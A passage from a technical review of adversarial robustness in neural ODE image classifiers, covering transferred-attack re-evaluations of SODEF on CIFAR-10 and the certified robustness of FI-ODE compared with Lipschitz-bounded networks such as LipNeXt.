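In a similar test, Kang and colleagues had run AutoAttack on TRADES and passed the resulting images to SODEF. They measured 61.94% accuracy, compared with 57.76% under direct attack. Croce and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images and obtained 60.9%. They explained why the test could not have found the weakness, even though its result looked like evidence against masking.

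By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. TRADES correctly classifies 85.48% of test images when they are clean and 53.69% under attack, so AutoAttack altered only the difference, about 32% of the images. The other 68% reached SODEF unchanged. They included every image on which TRADES is robust, and SODEF classifies nearly all of those clean images correctly. Even if every altered image had fooled SODEF, its accuracy would have stayed close to 54%. The test could therefore show that SODEF was better than TRADES or about equal to it, but hardly that it was worse.

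The altered images were not a very demanding test either. Once AutoAttack has found a wrong answer, it does not go on to increase the network's confidence in it, so many of its images may lie just beyond TRADES's decision boundary. A network with a slightly different boundary can classify some of those images correctly without being more robust.

Croce and colleagues therefore ran APGD against TRADES for 100 steps on every image and tested the result on SODEF whether or not it had fooled TRADES. They used three losses (cross-entropy, the CW score gap, and a rescaled score gap aimed at each of three wrong classes) and counted an attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF.

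| Budget | TRADES, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The gain disappears in both norms. Croce and colleagues conclude that SODEF weakens the network it is meant to protect, and SODEF also doubles the computing time per image. The drop in robust accuracy is 17 images in one norm and 9 in the other, so it could partly be chance. The absence of a gain is much more certain, because SODEF's robust accuracy was measured with transferred attacks alone, and adding direct attacks could only lower it.

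The success of these transferred images fits the earlier argument that a more stable flow does not bring an image's features back once an attack has made the extractor place them where another class normally lies.

### A second extractor

SODEF achieved its best result on CIFAR-10 with a larger network by Rebuffi and colleagues, which was also adversarially trained. Kang and colleagues report in their repository that accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.58% without SODEF and 71.28% with it. Accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images was 73.38%, but about 74% of those images were unaltered, for the reason Croce and colleagues had identified.

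In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank published defenses by their best known robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as the standard test and stronger attacks where someone has found them. SODEF's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% because APGD attacks transferred from its underlying network broke another seven percent of the images. This placed it sixth on an early version of the leaderboard. At 71.28%, it would have been first, almost five points ahead of the network by Rebuffi and colleagues, which led with 66.56%.

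The two tests agree closely. SODEF appeared to improve robust accuracy by 4.1 and 4.7 points under direct attacks, but these gains became losses of 1.7 and 2.4 points once transferred APGD was included. With the second extractor, SODEF also raised clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73%. Higher clean accuracy with lower robust accuracy is a common trade-off in adversarial training, and retraining the layers after the extractor may have caused it here without any contribution from the stability of the flow.

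### The CIFAR-100 result

Both tests use CIFAR-10 and networks that were robust before SODEF was added. The 79.10% on CIFAR-100 comes from an extractor and flow trained together on clean images, with no robust network underneath, so the tests do not give a corrected value for it. They do remove one reason to believe it, because the same evaluation method overstated SODEF's robustness on both extractors.

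Similar defenses without adversarial training have done badly. SOBlock's accuracy fell from 62% to 0% when the attack changed. Croce and colleagues also re-tested a defense based on control theory that corrects a network's hidden states by pulling them back towards typical clean ones, much as SODEF is supposed to do. On adversarial images transferred from the undefended network, their copy kept 34.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the small budget of 2/255. APGD reduced this to 5.6% using approximate gradients, computed with the corrections held fixed, that ignore how the corrections depend on the image. The undefended network had 0% accuracy, so the defense still gave a small benefit.

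Croce and colleagues recommend several attacks that would also suit the CIFAR-100 network. RayS needs only the predicted class, so a flat gradient or identical scores would not stop it. An attacker could also replace the flow with the identity when computing gradients, to attack the extractor and read-out directly, and then run the altered images through the full network.

The dependence on T suggests an even simpler experiment. AutoAttack defeats SODEF on nearly every image at T = 6, so one could classify those adversarial images using the same weights at T = 8. If accuracy rose to about 79%, the extra time would be returning the attacked states to the right class. If it stayed near 4%, the longer run would only have made adversarial images harder for the attack to find.

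## Which of these classifiers come with a certified radius?

Failed attacks don't prove that a classifier is robust. Huang and colleagues (not the group that tested SONet) designed FI-ODE, an extension of LyaNet, to come with certificates. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given image within a stated radius changes the predicted class.

### What a trained penalty leaves unproved

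A certificate for a stable neural ODE needs an inequality that holds at every state in some set, for example that the Lyapunov function V decreases along the flow everywhere on the set's boundary. It also needs a bound on how far a change to the image can move the starting state or alter the flow. A stability penalty provides neither, because it discourages violations only at the states visited during training.

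*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a feature extractor during training when the distance between two nearby images' features is more than L = 0.032 times the distance between the images. If the extractor always stayed within this limit, dividing a safe distance in feature space by L would give a certified radius. But on CIFAR-10 the trained extractor exceeded the limit on 95% of the sampled pairs, and the average ratio was 0.081. The paper therefore calls its robustness results empirical.

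Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if no one can prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but its radius may be tiny. A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can be certified to make the same mistake on every nearby image.

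### Staying in a region instead of reaching a point

As in LyaNet, all images in FI-ODE start from the same state, and the image acts on the flow. The state z has one entry per class. The entries are never negative and always add up to 1, and at the start they are all equal. The largest entry at time T decides the class. For an image of class y, the Lyapunov function is

V(z) = 1 - (z_y - the largest other entry).

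V is 0 when class y has the entire total, 1 when it ties with its strongest rival, and above 1 when a rival leads. The sublevel set V ≤ 1 is therefore exactly the region where class y wins or ties. Luo and colleagues still include FI-ODE among the designs whose stable regions they consider mismatched with the decision regions, because it imposes its stability condition on a region fixed in advance.

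The classifier gets the right answer as long as the state is inside this region at time T, whether or not it is approaching an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues therefore require forward invariance, which is easier to prove than convergence. By a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, it is enough to check that the flow does not point outwards anywhere on the boundary, whereas convergence to a point would also restrict the flow throughout the interior.

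The check evaluates f at one state at a time, so it doesn't require solving the differential equation, and the result holds for every T. All classes tie at the starting state, so it is on the boundary. If the flow points strictly inwards along the whole boundary, the state enters the correct region immediately and stays there.

With two classes, the boundary is the single state (0.5, 0.5), and the condition is one inequality. With three classes, the boundary is two line segments that meet at the starting state. With ten classes, it is an eight-dimensional surface, so checking the condition takes a lot of computation.

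### How the proof reaches the image

Where class y ties with a rival i, V falls at the speed f_y - f_i. Suppose that changing the image by an l2 distance of ε changes f by at most Lε. The difference between two entries of f then changes by at most √2 · Lε. Theorem 3 of Huang and colleagues therefore requires, for the clean image x and at every boundary state z,

f_y(z, x) - f_i(z, x) ≥ √2 · L · ε

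for each rival i that ties with y there. If this holds, the flow does not point outwards for any image within ε of x. The theorem concerns the exact flow, so it does not cover errors of the numerical solver that the classifier uses in practice.

LyaNet's training doesn't restrict L, and Huang and colleagues found that their bound on it was on the order of 10^8. FI-ODE builds f from layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, so L is at most 1. Certifying the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) then requires class y to pull ahead of every class tied with it at a rate of at least 0.2.

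A filter after the network keeps the state's entries non-negative and summing to 1. It replaces the network's output with the closest velocity whose entries sum to zero and under which no entry z_j falls faster than about 2z_j. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so L stays at most 1. The filter also limits the speed at which class y can pull ahead of a tied rival to about 2. With an L of 10^8, the certified radius would be only about 10^(-8) even at this maximum speed.

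Training uses LyaNet's sampled loss, with 512 states per image. For the first ten epochs, Huang and colleagues sample uniformly from all allowed states. Over the next fifty, they gradually move the samples into the region where the correct class wins. Their appendix is inconsistent about how fast V should fall during training. One passage uses the theorem's minimum rate, which is 0.2 at the boundary, while another sets κ to 2.0, about the fastest rate the filter allows.

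### From a finite grid to the whole boundary

The boundary contains infinitely many states, so Huang and colleagues check a finite grid of boundary states whose entries are multiples of 1/N. They prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of some grid state in each entry. For ten classes and N = 40, the grid has 41.3 million states, about 50 times fewer than the roughly 2.05 billion in an equally dense grid over all allowed states.

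The condition must also hold between grid states. With N = 40, every boundary state lies within a Euclidean distance of about 0.08 of a grid state. If f changes no faster than the state, f_y - f_i can differ by at most 0.11 between the two, so a value of at least 0.31 at every grid state guarantees the required 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

A tighter method, CROWN, computes upper and lower linear bounds on the network's output over a small box around each grid state. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. I calculated the third column from the constants above.

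| Method and N | Grid states | Speed needed at grid states | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, 20 | 367,000 | 0.42 | 1.03 s | 0% |
| Lipschitz bound, 30 | 5.5 million | 0.35 | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz bound, 40 | 41.3 million | 0.31 | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| CROWN, 40 | 41.3 million | depends on the box | 240 s | 42.27% |

The same network's certified accuracy therefore ranges from 0% to 42%, depending on how much computation the proof uses. The times are presumably per image, because checking 41.3 million states in 2.8 seconds already requires a rate of about 15 million per second. At 240 seconds each, the 10,000 test images would take 28 days on one GPU. Running CROWN only on images that survive the attack and fail the faster check would reduce this to about nine days.

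The Lipschitz rows depend on an assumption that the complete flow may not satisfy. The network inside f changes no faster than the state, but the filter's limits on the velocity change about twice as fast. The 42.27% does not depend on this assumption, because the CROWN check also passes the range of states through the filter.

More classes would make the grid much larger. With 100 classes and N = 40, it would have about 10^35 states, and even if only a tiny fraction were on the boundary, there would be far too many to check.

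Huang and colleagues also applied the method to a controller that keeps a segway upright, a system with only three state variables. They wanted to prove that the segway stays within a safe region when each physical parameter is off by up to 2%. A controller trained on adversarial examples kept 97.8% of the tested trajectories in the region under the worst parameters that an attack found, but the proof failed. When training also used adaptive sampling, the controller kept all of them in the region and the proof succeeded. It took 55 minutes, compared with three seconds for a proof that ignored parameter errors.

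### The certified accuracies

On MNIST, FI-ODE reached a certified accuracy of 95.75% at an l2 radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. Huang and colleagues compared it with monotone deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for an equilibrium instead of following a flow towards it. A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant of such a model gave certified accuracies of 83.09% and 50.56% at the same radii. A more precise algebraic method certified 99 of the first 100 test images at radius 0.1, but Huang and colleagues note that it takes 1,350 seconds per image and doesn't scale to CIFAR-10.

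The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent at an l2 radius of 0.141. The attack was PGD for the equilibrium model and AutoAttack for the others.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model with Lipschitz certificate | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
| Neural ODE with orthogonal layers, no Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet training with orthogonal layers | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
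| LyaNet training with adaptive sampling, L unrestricted | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| FI-ODE (all three parts) | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The network with no certified images had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.81%. It may be the most robust of the five, but its bound on L is too large to prove any robustness. For FI-ODE, the true robust accuracy lies between 42.27% and 67.45%, so it is unknown whether the classifier is robust on about a quarter of the test images.

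A certificate is possible only if L is restricted. Adaptive sampling raises certified accuracy by only 0.84 points, but it raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points.

Certified accuracy rises from 16.81% to 41.43% with Lyapunov training, but this comparison favours the networks trained that way. The certificate requires the inequality to hold at every boundary state, including states that no trajectory visits, and only Lyapunov training is designed to satisfy it there. The network without this training may be robust on many images that fail the check only because the inequality is violated at unvisited states.

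### Does the differential equation help the certificate?

FI-ODE's conditions imply that a much simpler classifier, an ordinary network with no ODE solver, does at least as well. It evaluates the trained f once at the starting state and returns the class with the largest entry of f.

All classes tie at the starting state, so FI-ODE's condition applies there to every class other than y. If FI-ODE certifies an image at radius ε, then f_y exceeds every other entry of f by at least √2 · Lε at the starting state. A perturbation of length ε can change each of these differences by at most that much, so it cannot put another class ahead. The simple classifier is therefore also certified at radius ε for that image.

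The simpler certificate, which checks the inequality only at the starting state, must give a certified accuracy of at least 42.27% on CIFAR-10, and it needs one evaluation of f instead of 41.3 million. The accuracy could be higher, because some images may satisfy the inequality at the starting state but violate it elsewhere on the boundary. The flow therefore adds no certified images. Lyapunov training may still be a useful way to train f, but testing this would require comparing it with ordinary large-margin training, using the simpler certificate for both.

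### Networks that need only a forward pass

Lipschitz-bounded networks are built around this simpler certificate. If a network's class scores have a joint Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

(highest score - second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the radius is 0.141. The calculation takes one forward pass because L is known in advance.

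The same idea works for a neural ODE without any knowledge of its basins. If the extractor has Lipschitz constant L_h and the flow stretches distances by at most a factor C up to time T, then an image change of length ε moves the final state by at most C · L_h · ε. The image is safe if the margin at the read-out is large enough to tolerate a shift of that size. The certified radius therefore depends on the size of the margin relative to C · L_h, not on where the trajectories would eventually converge.

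*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier networks of this type on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the much larger ImageNet, it reports a gain of up to 8% in certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.

FI-ODE is more than 20 points behind the first group and 34 points behind the second. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 67.45%, about nine points below the certified accuracy of the networks trained with extra data. FI-ODE would therefore be less robust than those networks at this radius even if no other attack could lower that figure. Part of the difference may come from size and training data, as FI-ODE's image encoder has only seven layers.

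LipNeXt also uses orthogonal matrices, but its updates keep them orthogonal, using at most five extra matrix multiplications each. It replaces convolutions with shifts that move parts of the features to neighbouring positions, leaving their length unchanged. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

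Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The certified radius grows with the size of the majority. The method works with any classifier, including a neural ODE, but it needs many forward passes per image and its guarantee holds only with high probability. FI-ODE and LipNeXt give deterministic certificates.

### Other certificates for neural ODEs

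*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* calls verifying high-dimensional neural ODEs an open problem and proposes a framework called GAINS. One obstacle is that an adaptive solver's step size can vary over a continuous range, so the images within an attack budget can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps. GAINS uses solvers with variable but discrete step sizes, which makes the possible sequences easier for a verifier to cover.

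*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* avoids the large grid. It builds a larger auxiliary system and shows that if this system satisfies a sign condition at a single point, a polytope (a region with flat sides) is forward invariant in the original system. The method scales to more than 50 state variables and runs faster than Lyapunov-based sampling. Its examples are control systems, but the region where FI-ODE predicts a given class is also a polytope, so the method might be worth trying there.

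Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, train a classifier with barrier functions, which keep the state inside a set without requiring it to converge. Their generalisation guarantee for robustness against attacks concerns how often robustness fails on new images, whereas a certified radius applies to a single image.

### SODEF, LyaNet and ASODE as trained

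The papers that introduced SODEF, LyaNet and ASODE measure robustness with attacks, not with certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe SODEF's robustness as an empirical improvement without formal guarantees. The closest result to a certified accuracy for LyaNet is the 0% in the table above, which comes from a network with LyaNet's training and an unrestricted L. That network used FI-ODE's state space and adaptive sampling, so it is not the original LyaNet.

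FI-ODE's certificate does not apply directly to SODEF, where the image affects only the starting state and f is the same for every image. A proof for SODEF would have to bound how far an attack can move the features, then show that the flow carries every state within that distance to the right class. The first step needs a useful Lipschitz bound for a feature extractor that was not designed to have one, and the second is hard with 640 features. In ASODE the image itself is the starting state, so the first step is unnecessary, but the second involves a time-dependent flow in 3,072 dimensions.

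The transferred attacks limit the certified accuracy that SODEF on top of TRADES could reach. On the 1,000 images that Croce and colleagues tested, it could be at most 52.2% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and at most 58.2% at an l2 radius of 0.5.
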